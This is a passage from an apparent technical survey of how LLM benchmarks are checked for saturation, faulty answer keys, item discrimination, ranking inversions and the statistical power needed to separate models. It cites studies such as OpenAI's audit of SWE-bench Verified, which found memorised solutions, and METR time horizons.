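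For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions that test knowledge and reasoning, S is 0.621 and D is 0.665, which gives a headroom of 0.630. Surprisingly, the forecast gap (D) is larger than the present gap (S), because D uses the plain average while S gives extra weight to strong models, which score higher. This difference in averaging has little effect on the results, since changing the weights of S and D barely changes the overall ranking of benchmarks.

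| Benchmark | Headroom | Models with scores |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroBench (visual reasoning) | 0.869 | 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.630 | 56 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 0.275 | 57 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.173 | 47 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.115 | 61 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.087 | 10 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.056 | 6 |

The two AIME rows show that new questions do not restore headroom if they are no harder than the old ones. AIME is an annual American mathematics competition for school students. Within months of its release, the 2026 exam had less headroom than the 2025 exam, partly because only six models, all recent, had scores on it. New questions protect a benchmark against models that have seen the answers, which is a separate problem from saturation. Harder questions help more, though sometimes only modestly. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to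 the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, has a headroom of 0.173, compared with 0.119 for the original.

The measure can mislead anyone comparing the best models, because it averages over every model with a reported score, including some released more than a year before the newest. The leaders usually have less room to improve than it indicates. A low value can also be misleading. Tau2-bench-Telecom, a customer-service benchmark for AI agents, has a headroom of only 0.111, yet its 10th and 90th percentile scores were 64 points apart. It could still separate weak models from strong ones, even if the strong ones were near the top.

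Zhou and colleagues measured the slope of each case's curve at the ability of the best model in their panel. A slope near zero means that further gains in ability will hardly change the result. GSM8K had the lowest average slope of their 11 benchmarks, which agrees with its low headroom in the larger study.

Tests of long tasks face the same problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. As in item response theory, the measure is a point of 50% success, but the scale of difficulty is human working time. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, so measuring better models required longer ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes an update,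 Time Horizon 1.1, that added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones.

Such additions soon become too easy. According to *METR Time Horizons*, models' time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, which means they double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a task that matches the best model's time horizon today will be half as long as needed in under four months. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate if a contractor has to work through each one to establish how long it takes.

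### Hard cases and broken cases

Keeping only the cases that every current model fails counters saturation, but it also raises the share of cases with wrong answer keys, because models fail those too. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 candidate cases have wrong keys, and that 98% of these and 10% of the sound cases are failed by every model. The filter then keeps 490 broken cases and 950 sound ones, so 34% of the "hard" set is broken.

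The share of broken cases grows as models improve. If only 2% of sound cases are still too hard for every model, the filter keeps 190 of them and the same 490 broken cases, so 72% of the set is broken. Under the original assumptions, keeping the broken share below 5% would require a candidate pool with an error rate of about 0.5%. Checking the cases after filtering takes less work. A reviewer who found 80% of the 490 broken cases and rejected no sound ones would reduce the broken share from 34% to about 9%.

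These rates are hypothetical, but BenchBench offers some evidence that harder cases are more often defective. Zheng and colleagues generated 16,669 cases and kept 14,893 after automatic checks for problems such as ambiguity, wrong keys and answers that nobody could verify. The share they dropped rose with the difficulty that the writing model had declared:

| Declared difficulty | Generated | Kept | Dropped |
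|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 2,272 | 2,174 | 4% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 3,819 | 6% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 4,784 | 11% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 2,872 | 16% |
| 5 (hardest) | 1,554 | 1,244 | 20% |

Some of this trend may come from the format of the questions. The checks removed 24% of cases that required a structured answer but only 6% of single-answer multiple-choice questions, and harder cases may have used formats with high removal rates more often. A language model also made some of the quality judgements, and it could mistake a hard question for a flawed one. Two human reviewers then examined a sample of the generated cases. At least one found a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146 cases that both fully rated, but they agreed too little for this to establish the true rate.

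Across the six models that wrote cases for every part of the study, Zheng and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.62 between the share of a model's cases dropped as invalid and the average discrimination of the rest. They conclude that many hard-looking sets are hard because of errors and ambiguity. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because it comes from only six models and depends mostly on one of them. GPT-5 mini had both the lowest share of dropped cases (3.5%) and the highest discrimination, and without it the correlation is only −0.15.

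Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their feasibility estimates. In 51 of the 55 pairs among their 11 benchmarks, the harder benchmark had the lower average feasibility. TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, was the hardest and the least feasible. They attribute low feasibility mainly to vague or underspecified questions. However, with so few models, some low-feasibility questions may be sound but too hard for all of them.

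People have to examine the cases to tell the two apart, and SWE-bench Verified has had an unusually thorough review. Each of its 500 problems gives a model a description of a fault in real software and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests check the model's solution. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to remove faulty ones. Each problem had three reviewers.

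In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

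- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for one repair imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.
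- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

About 82 problems were therefore flawed, or at least 16% of the whole set, since the engineers did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed", according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. By either figure, flaws were far more common among the hard problems than in the whole set, as expected from the calculation above.

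These flaws can leave less headroom than a score suggests. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% could gain fewer than three points rather than 19.

Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and found that each could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean only that a model was trained on more of the answers.

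Such problems can also mislead a tester who relies on success rates. If only the models that have seen the solution pass a broken case, its p is low but plausible, and it looks like a hard, well-calibrated case. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised solutions. Zhu and colleagues found a headroom of 0.446 on that benchmark.

That figure has the same uncertainty as the 0.630 for Humanity's Last Exam. The headroom formula uses reported scores without checking the answer keys, so it counts every failure on a broken case as room for improvement.

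## Whether a single case tells strong models from weak ones

In the six-case table, only the best model, A, passes case 4, and only the worst, D, passes case 5. The two cases still have the same success rate and therefore the same variance. Distinguishing them requires a signed measure, which is positive when stronger models do better on the case and negative when weaker models do.

### Correlation with the remaining cases

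The simplest such measure is the correlation between the models' results on a case and their totals on all the other cases. On case 4 the results are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the totals on the other five cases are 3, 3, 2 and 2, which gives a correlation of +0.58. On case 5 the results are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the other totals are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives −0.77. The tester leaves the case out of the total because every case correlates with itself, so including it would raise the correlation. Here the figures would rise to +0.87 and −0.52, but in a set of a thousand cases the difference is tiny.

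A bad case can distort the figures for good ones. Case 2 is sound, since A, B and C pass it and D fails, but its correlation with the rest is zero because D gains an extra point from case 5. Without case 5, the correlation rises to 0.52. One bad case has little influence in a large set, but a fault in the scoring program can affect many cases at once.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, worked out when results on a case should correlate positively with the total score. They start from the common practice of reporting one average score per model. If that average captures everything the cases reveal about a model, then a single ability underlies all the cases, and models with more of that ability are more likely to pass each one. Models that pass one case will then tend to pass the others, so every case correlates positively with the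 total. This may not hold when a set draws on several abilities. For example, a sound case that requires a very short answer might correlate negatively with a set in which long, thorough answers usually pass.

### The slope of the curve

The slope a of the item response curve is also negative when the chance of passing falls as ability rises. Estimating the slope takes results from many models. With only four models, the best-fitting slope for case 4 is infinite, because a vertical step between A and B matches the results perfectly.

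Zhou and colleagues used PSN-IRT, their own method, to estimate slopes for their 41,871 cases. One neural network takes a model's identity and outputs its ability. A second takes a case's identity and outputs its slope, difficulty, guessing rate and feasibility. The curve converts these five numbers into a probability of passing, and training adjusts both networks until the probabilities fit the recorded passes and failures.

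On results held back from training, the method predicted 80% of passes and failures correctly, against 72% for the best conventional fit. The researchers also split the test data in two and estimated the models' abilities from each part. Both parts ranked the 12 models identically, while under most of the other methods the two rankings differed by one swapped pair (a Kendall's tau of 0.97). After retraining on a random 70% of the cases, the new slopes correlated with the old ones at 0.74, compared with at least 0.83 for the other three case parameters. The slopes may be stable enough for comparing whole benchmarks, but they are a weak basis for rejecting a single case.

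MATH, a set of competition problems, had the highest average slope of the 11 benchmarks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the lowest. Ranked by information instead, GPQA Diamond came first and MATH tenth, because a steep slope helps distinguish only models whose ability is close to the case's difficulty. The panel included four much weaker models, and a case that they fail and all the others pass has a steep slope. When Zhou and colleagues picked the 1,000 cases with the steepest slopes, the scores of a mixed group of models had a variance of 0.18. Without the weak models, the variance was zero to four decimal places. A steep slope estimated on a panel of weak and strong models can therefore be useless for choosing between leading models.

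Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *MetaEval*, use more of the data, namely which option each model chose on a multiple-choice question. Every option k has a plausibility bₖ. A model either knows the answer or doesn't, with a probability that depends on its abilities, and knowing adds a bonus d to the correct option. A model that knows then picks the correct option with probability

P = exp(b + d) / (exp(b + d) + Σ exp(bₖ)),

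where b is the plausibility of the correct option and the sum runs over the wrong ones. For a model that doesn't know, d drops out. With four equally plausible options, such a model is right 25% of the time. A d of 2 raises this to 71% for a model that knows, and a d of −1 lowers it to 11%. The bonus d is the case's discrimination.

The data came from 213 models on five benchmarks. To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues sorted each benchmark's cases into five groups by d and ranked the models on each group alone. Rankings from the highest group had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with those from the full benchmark. MuSR (multi-step reasoning), GPQA and MMLU-Pro had many cases with a negative d, and rankings from the lowest group tended to be reversed.

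This check is partly circular, because the cases in each group also help determine the full ranking. A second check, on models held out of the fitting, is more convincing. The researchers estimated each model's ability from a small number of cases and predicted its results on the rest. Cases with a high d gave errors about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than cases with a d near zero.

### Counting inversions

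Qian and colleagues count inversions directly. Their measure, Capability Alignment Deviation, compares models only within a family, such as the three sizes of Qwen3, and assumes that the model with more parameters is stronger. For every case and every pair of models in a family, it records whether the stronger model fails and the weaker one passes. Then

score = exp(−12 × inversions / comparisons).

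Despite the name, a higher score is better, and a set with no inversions scores 1. Qian and colleagues call a score above 0.6 good and one below 0.4 a sign of significant quality issues. These thresholds are conventions, because they chose the factor of 12 to spread out the scores of the benchmarks they had.

If the four models in the small table were one family, their six pairs and six cases would give 36 comparisons. The only three inversions are on case 5, between D and each of A, B and C. The score would be exp(−12 × 3/36), or 0.37, which is below the 0.4 threshold. Removing case 5 would raise it to 1.

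Across 11 models and 15 benchmarks, ARC, a set of school science questions, had the highest score and SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the lowest. Their scores of 0.87 and 0.23 correspond to inversions in 1.2% and 12% of comparisons. Some benchmarks varied greatly between families:

| Benchmark | All families | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
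| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| OmniMath (mathematics) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| SIQA | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The figures need some caution. MMLU-Pro's overall score of 0.36 is inconsistent with the rest of its row. The overall inversion rate is a weighted average of the family rates, so the score should lie between 0.51 and 0.57. Elsewhere in the paper, averages from resampled data put ARC at 0.94 and SIQA at 0.49, which would move SIQA from the worst category to the middle one.

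Much of the variation between families comes from the weaker model's success rate, not the quality of the questions. An inversion requires the weaker model to pass, so the share of inversions can't exceed that rate. The smaller Llama model solved only 0.2% of OmniMath, which alone guarantees the family a score of about 0.98. The two larger Qwen3 models solved 57% and 62%, which left room for many inversions.

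Very easy sets have the same advantage, because stronger models rarely fail on them. A set where two equally good models each pass 95% of cases at random would score 0.57, while one where they each pass 50% would score 0.05, although neither set tells the two models apart. Dividing the number of inversions by the number of comparisons in which the models differ would remove this effect, giving 50% for both sets.

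### Inversions that come from chance

A sound case can produce many inversions when each model runs only once. Suppose the stronger model passes a case on 80% of its runs and the weaker one on 60%. The probability that the stronger model fails and the weaker one passes is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. A set containing only such cases would score 0.24, even though the stronger model has a clear advantage on each one.

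SIQA's score is almost the same. Qian and colleagues conclude from its low scores in all four families that the benchmark has inherent design issues, but guessing would also lower its score in every family. SIQA questions have three options, so a guesser would answer 33% correctly, and the 11 models answered between 25% and 54% correctly. It is also unclear how much their answers would vary between runs. The paper describes the decoding as greedy, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, but lists a temperature of 0.7, at which they would vary.

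Repeated runs reduce the noise. If a model has to pass at least three of five runs, the stronger model in the example passes the case 94% of the time and the weaker one 68%. Inversions fall from 12% to 4%, and the score rises from 0.24 to 0.62, which counts as good. With enough runs, however, both models would always pass by majority vote, and the case would no longer separate them. It is better to record each model's share of passed runs and test whether a reversal is larger than chance would produce.

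Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, built a test of this kind. They ran six models 20 times on every case and ordered the models by their accuracy on the benchmark. For each case, the method adjusts the models' success rates as little as possible so that they never fall from a weaker model to a stronger one, by averaging neighbours that are out of order. If a weaker model passes 15 runs and the next stronger one passes 12, both get 13.5. The method then measures how much worse the adjusted rates fit the results than the original ones do. It simulates how often chance alone would produce a misfit that large, and flags the case if this happens 5% of the time or less.

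The researchers repeated this with three panels. These are the percentages of cases they flagged:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56 | 48 | 58 |
| MMLU | 32 | 27 | 31 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25 | 26 | 37 |
| PopQA (general knowledge) | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| GSM8K | 9 | 4 | 28 |
| MATH | 8 | 4 | 7 |

Since the test can flag up to about 5% of sound cases by mistake, the 4% rates for GSM8K and MATH are not evidence of faulty questions. GSM8K's rate rises to 28% on the mixed panel, probably because model families have different strengths. This supports Qian and colleagues' decision to compare models only within a family.

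The GPQA rates are far too high for run-to-run noise to explain. However, repeated runs don't rule out lucky guesses. The Qwen3 models scored only 29% to 58% on these four-option questions, and a weak model that doesn't know the answer may choose the same option in all 20 runs and happen to be right.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a stronger panel of 114 models, including leading ones, and flagged only 6 of 165 questions in GPQA's Diamond subset. Their test detects a different pattern, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still a reason not to read 56% as the share of broken questions in GPQA.

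Cutting the number of runs is risky. Hu and colleagues found that five runs led to the same decision as 20 on 65% of GPQA cases and 94% of GSM8K cases. The GSM8K figure is only three percentage points above the 91% agreement that a test flagging nothing would have reached.

However, more runs can't make up for a small panel. If only one of four models passes a case, and which one is random, the weakest model will be the one that passes a quarter of the time, so case 5's correlation of −0.77 is weak evidence of a fault. In a panel of 12 unrelated models, a sound case with a true correlation of 0.3 will show a negative correlation roughly one time in six. With 60 models, this falls to about one in 100. Related models add less information. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

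### What a negative value can mean

When chance is an unlikely explanation, someone has to read the case. One GSM8K question that Hu and colleagues flagged is about a man who staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 AM until 11 PM. The correct answer is 1,800, but the answer key gives 360, which would be right if he had stopped at 11 AM. Six Qwen3 models, ordered from smallest to largest, were marked correct on 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 of 20 runs. The three largest scored zero because they gave the right answer every time.

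Ambiguous questions produce less regular score patterns. An MMLU question asks which fallacy a person commits by supporting a claim with irrelevant information. Two of its options, "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", name the same fallacy, but the answer key lists only the first as correct. Every model chose one of these two options on every run, and their scores in order of strength were 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1. Truong and colleagues found an ambiguous question in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, which asks for a negative stereotype of a South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that took the word literally and wrote about a bird got better safety scores.

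Sometimes the question and key are fine but the scoring program makes mistakes. In the GSM8K results that Truong and colleagues analysed, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They inspected 100 questions and judged about 30 invalid, nearly all because of scoring. A reviewer who read only the question and key would miss such faults, which can also have a large effect on rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place on GSM8K after a revision of the benchmark.

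A negative value can also come from a real weakness in strong models. Land and Bikel point out that weak models may answer a difficult question almost at random while stronger ones all give the same plausible wrong answer. The weak models then do better, and the results look the same as those from a wrong answer key. Deleting the case would hide this shared mistake.

### How well the statistics find faulty cases

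Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in each of nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions, a measure closely related to the correlation with the total score. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the benchmark with the highest rate of confirmed flaws, they found flaws in 84% of the 50.

Land and Bikel compared several statistics for detecting wrong answer keys, using almost 21,000 cases from seven benchmarks. Their own indicator fits two curves to each case. The strongest models should nearly always match the key under the first curve, which has a ceiling of 100%, and nearly always contradict it under the second, which has a ceiling of zero. If the second curve fits better, the key is suspect. The table gives the percentage of wrong keys among the cases that each statistic ranks as most suspicious.

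| Statistic | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two curves | 98 | 95 |
| Low correlation with the remaining cases | 98 | 88 |
| Low slope | 95 | 73 |
| High share of models that contradict the key | 80 | 74 |

The simple correlation does as well as the new indicator for the first 100 cases but does worse further down the list. These percentages may be too high, because GPT-5.4 labelled keys as wrong using the judgements of several strong models, and the indicator also detects disagreement between strong models and the key.

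Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, instead used lists of faulty questions from earlier reviews. They measured how often a statistic ranks a random faulty case as more suspicious than a random sound one, where chance would give 50%. Their own statistic averages a signed measure of association over all pairs of cases. On GSM8K, it reached 87%, as did the correlation with the remaining cases and the slope. On high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, it reached 91%, compared with 79% for the correlation and 71% for the slope. A tester can therefore start with the correlation, which needs no curve fitting, and add a pairwise measure if they can review only a few cases.

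All of this depends on a large panel. Land and Bikel removed models while keeping the range of abilities, and the precision of their top 100 fell:

| Models in the panel | Wrong keys in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

A case that every model fails can't yield a correlation or a slope, however large the panel, because the results don't vary. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 cases on which all the generative models gave the same answer. Most of those answers were correct, but the remaining cases need a separate review, because the answer key may be wrong when every model disagrees with it.

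Flagged cases can also expose a suspicious model. Land and Bikel's panel included six reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the suspect keys, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but the responses alone can't show which.

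## Whether the whole set separates capability tiers

Even if every case in a set is sound, two models can still get nearly the same score, so testers also measure how well the whole set separates models. The common measures can give conflicting results for the same set because some depend on the gaps between models, some on the average score and some on the number of models.

### Gaps between neighbouring tiers

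The simplest measure is the gap in average score between each tier and the one below it. If each model in the small table is its own tier, A leads B by one case in six, or 17 points, and B leads C by the same amount, but C and D tie. The average of the three gaps is 11 points, which doesn't show the tie. This average depends only on the scores of the top and bottom tiers, because the gaps add up to the difference between those two scores. The smallest gap is a better measure for a tester who cares about every tier.

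A few very low scores can produce most of the gap between two models' averages. GrowLoop gives zero to any reply with a fatal fault, such as a safety breach. Lin and colleagues found such faults in 12.8% of the best model's replies and 23.4% of the second-best model's. That difference accounts for about 8 of the 11.4 points between their averages, so the two models are much closer on the rest of their replies.

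Cliff's delta is less sensitive to extreme scores because it uses only their order:

delta = P(stronger model's score is higher) − P(stronger model's score is lower).

To calculate delta, a tester compares every score of one model with every score of the other. Delta is 1 if the stronger model's worst score is higher than the weaker model's best, and 0 if neither model tends to score higher.

A wide range of difficulty lowers delta because these comparisons mix easy cases with hard ones. Suppose the stronger model scores 90, 70 and 50 on three cases and the weaker one scores 80, 60 and 40. The stronger model wins every case by 10 points, but it wins only six of the nine comparisons and loses three, so delta is 0.33. The 11.4-point gap in GrowLoop also has a delta of 0.33. When both models have answered the same cases, comparing their scores case by case is more informative, and would give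 a delta of 1 in the three-case example.

For pass/fail cases, Cliff's delta equals the difference in success rates, so it adds no information. A passes four of the six cases and B passes three, which gives a delta of 1/6.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Without tiers, a tester can calculate the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than some threshold. Deniz and colleagues use one percentage point. Five of the six pairs in the small table exceed it, but with six cases the smallest nonzero gap is 17 points, so the threshold only distinguishes ties from non-ties.

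One unusual model changes the range from best to worst score more than it changes the share of model pairs that differ by more than 3 points. In SSP-Bench, the range is similar on the hallucination test (46.5 points) and the safety test (47.7 points). Most of the hallucination range comes from one small model that scored 46.4%, while the others scored between about 86% and 93%. As a result, only 62% of pairs differ by more than 3 points on hallucination, compared with 83% on safety.

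Zhu and colleagues count two models as different if their scores differ by more than a threshold, set at 2% of the range of scores on each benchmark. Their differentiation ratio is 1.00 for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 0.62 for GSM8K, although the middle 80% of scores is similarly wide on both (12 and 14 points). The HumanEval ratio is based on only four models, and the threshold there was about 0.3 points. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth 0.6 points, so any two models that didn't tie counted as different.

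If the threshold shrinks with the range, the ratio also doesn't show when all the scores are close together. Four models that scored 90.0, 90.1, 90.2 and 90.3 would get a ratio of 1.00 too. Zhu and colleagues therefore combine the ratio with a second measure, the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

### Spread relative to the average

Benchmark²'s Discriminability Score combines the spread of scores with the share of separated pairs:

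score = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart).

In the small table, the totals 4, 3, 2 and 2 have a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83, which is 0.30 of the mean. Five of the six pairs of totals differ, so the score is 0.30 × √(5/6), or 0.28. Without case 5, the inversion, the totals are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the score rises to 0.45.

Removing case 1, which every model passes, raises the score almost as much, to 0.43, even though the differences between the totals stay the same. Removing case 6, which every model fails, has no effect. This is because the formula divides by the mean, so for the same spread, harder sets score higher. Two models that score 10 and 20 have a spread-to-mean ratio of 0.33, while two that score 80 and 90 have a ratio of 0.06. If the tester counted failures instead of passes, the second pair would have the higher ratio.

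This lean shows in the scores that Qian and colleagues report for 11 models:

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest model score (%) | Discriminability Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0–53 | 0.74 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 9–40 | 0.34 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 11–32 | 0.31 |
| MATH-500 | 49–87 | 0.16 |
| ARC | 56–95 | 0.11 |

They consider a score above 0.4 good and one below 0.2 minimal. By that standard ARC barely separates the models, although model scores span 39 points on ARC and only 21 on IFBench. AIME 2024 has the widest range in the table, but its low average also raises its score on this measure. The 2-point threshold also has little effect there, because the year's two exams have 30 questions in total, each worth more than 3 points.

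Qian and colleagues also observe that benchmarks rarely have both high discriminability and few inversions. For easy sets such as ARC, the formulas alone could explain this, because a high average lowers the Discriminability Score and limits the number of inversions.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, do not divide by the mean. They multiply the standard deviation of the scores by the correlation between the scores and the logarithm of model size, measured in parameters, and use the result to weight benchmarks in a combined ranking. Their scores for eight Qwen3 models show how much the choice of formula matters:

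| Measure | MMLU | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs more than 2 points apart | 27 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Standard deviation | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| STEM's measure | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Discriminability Score | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The two benchmarks separate the same number of pairs, STEM's measure puts MMLU ahead, and the Discriminability Score rates SuperGPQA twice as high.

The correlation in STEM's measure is meant to favour benchmarks on which larger models do better, but it measures how close the points are to a straight line, not whether the models are in the right order. A smaller model beats a larger one in three of the 28 pairs on GPQA and in only one on GSM8K. Yet the correlation is higher for GPQA (0.89) than for GSM8K (0.84), because GSM8K scores flatten out near the maximum. Size is also an imperfect guide to strength, since two of the eight models use only a fraction of their parameters at a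 time.

### How many cases a gap requires

None of these formulas includes the number of cases. A set of 6,000 cases with the same proportions as the small table would also have a Discriminability Score of 0.28, but its ranking would be far more reliable, because with only six cases a different sample could easily reverse the order of two models.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that when two models answer the same cases, the effective sample size is only the number of cases on which they disagree. Let d be the share of cases on which the models disagree, g the gap between their success rates and n the number of cases. The difference between the models' scores on a single case is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of d − g², so the standard error of the gap is √((d − g²)/n).

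A common target is an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real gap with a test at the 5% significance level. For that, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 for the power. Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g².

This is equivalent to the formula used by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. It gives the following numbers of cases:

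| Gap | Models disagree on 5% | On 20% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 970 | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 5 points | 150 | 620 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | impossible | 150 | 310 |

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to tell them apart. The difficulty of the cases matters only because it affects how often the models disagree. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between models and their compressed versions.

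The number of questions needed to separate two models depends on how often they disagree, as two pairs from an MMLU-Pro leaderboard show. The second- and third-ranked models were 1.73 points apart, and Kotawala calculates that detecting this gap takes 778 questions. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart, but by the same calculation detecting that gap takes 5,786 questions. These figures imply that the first pair disagreed on about 3% of questions and the second pair on about 26%.

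Many leaderboard gaps are too small for the number of cases behind them. Kotawala made 40 comparisons among five models on four benchmarks. None of the seven gaps of 2 points or less met the target, but six of the ten between 2 and 5 points did, as did all 23 gaps above 5 points. Even MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, was too small for four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten.

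A gap that misses the target of 2.8 standard errors may still be real, because the target corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, much stricter than the usual 0.05. The gap between the eighth and ninth models on the MMLU-Pro list narrowly missed it, with a p-value of about 0.007.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Under that assumption, 432 questions should be enough to detect the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and when Kotawala corrected for this, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions. With the same correction for all nine pairs, six missed the target instead of four. The correction is rough because there are only 14 subjects, and it matters mainly to a tester who wants the ranking to hold for subjects outside the benchmark.

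Separating models within a category is much harder than separating them on the whole set. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 cases in its main comparison. At a 1% significance level, the smallest detectable gap among its five best fine-tuned systems is 3.6 points, and no two of them differ by more than 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 cases. If two systems disagree on a quarter of those, the gap has to be 34 points to be detectable, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

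### Fixed thresholds and significance

Deniz and colleagues describe their threshold of one point as the noise floor. They also report what share of pairs counts as separated under other thresholds:

| Test | 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95% | 94% | 86% | 83% |
| Hallucination | 92% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Over-refusal | 93% | 87% | 78% | 74% |
| Privacy | 98% | 96% | 91% | 87% |

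The safety test has 1,768 prompts, so if two models disagree on 20% of them, the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points. Two equally safe models would then differ by more than 1 point 35% of the time, by more than 2 points 6% of the time and by more than 3 points 0.5% of the time. The observed 94% is far above 35%, so most of the separation is real, but this doesn't mean that 94% of the pairs differ significantly.

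Noise differs between pairs of models, so raising the threshold to 2 or 3 points for every pair would not solve the problem. Two models that pass 99% and 98% of the safety prompts can disagree on at most 3% of them. The standard error of the gap between them is therefore at most 0.4 points, and the one-point gap is significant. The same gap could easily be chance if both models score around 70% and disagree on 20% of the prompts.

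The noise also varies between benchmarks. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, calculated the smallest detectable gap for each one, averaged over all pairs of its nine models. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gap ranged from 0.008 for a benchmark of patient instructions to 0.087 for N2C2. A threshold of 0.02 would therefore be too strict for the first and far too lenient for the second.

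A fixed margin is especially unreliable when the set is very small. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system that builds coding benchmarks for groups of developers in one organisation and requires stronger tiers to lead weaker ones by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system repeats this check on held-out tasks, but each group had only 21 to 24 of them. In one group, a pair of models missed the margin by 0.002, a gap that about five more marks out of 100 on a single task would have closed.

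Testers can also estimate the detectable gap by experiment. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of music perception, drew random subsets of its questions and artificially shifted the models' scores apart until a test could separate every pair. The gap needed was 8 points with 150 questions, 3 points with 750 and 2 points with 1,500. These figures are too optimistic for a single run, because each test used results from ten subsets of the stated size.

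A confidence interval for each model's score accounts for the number of cases. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, defined separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap. They calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling a judge model's verdicts. Among 20 then-leading models, their benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs, while MT-Bench, an older set of conversation tasks, separated 22.6%. The two benchmarks' rank correlations with human preferences were much closer, at 0.93 and 0.90, so correlation alone would not have shown most of the difference.

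Size explains part of Arena-Hard-Auto's advantage. It has 500 prompts and MT-Bench has 160, which by itself would make its confidence intervals about 40% narrower. Better prompts also help when the number stays the same. In a comparison of two 250-prompt sets drawn from the same real conversations, the set that a language model had helped to select separated 86.7% of model pairs, while a random set separated 75.6%.

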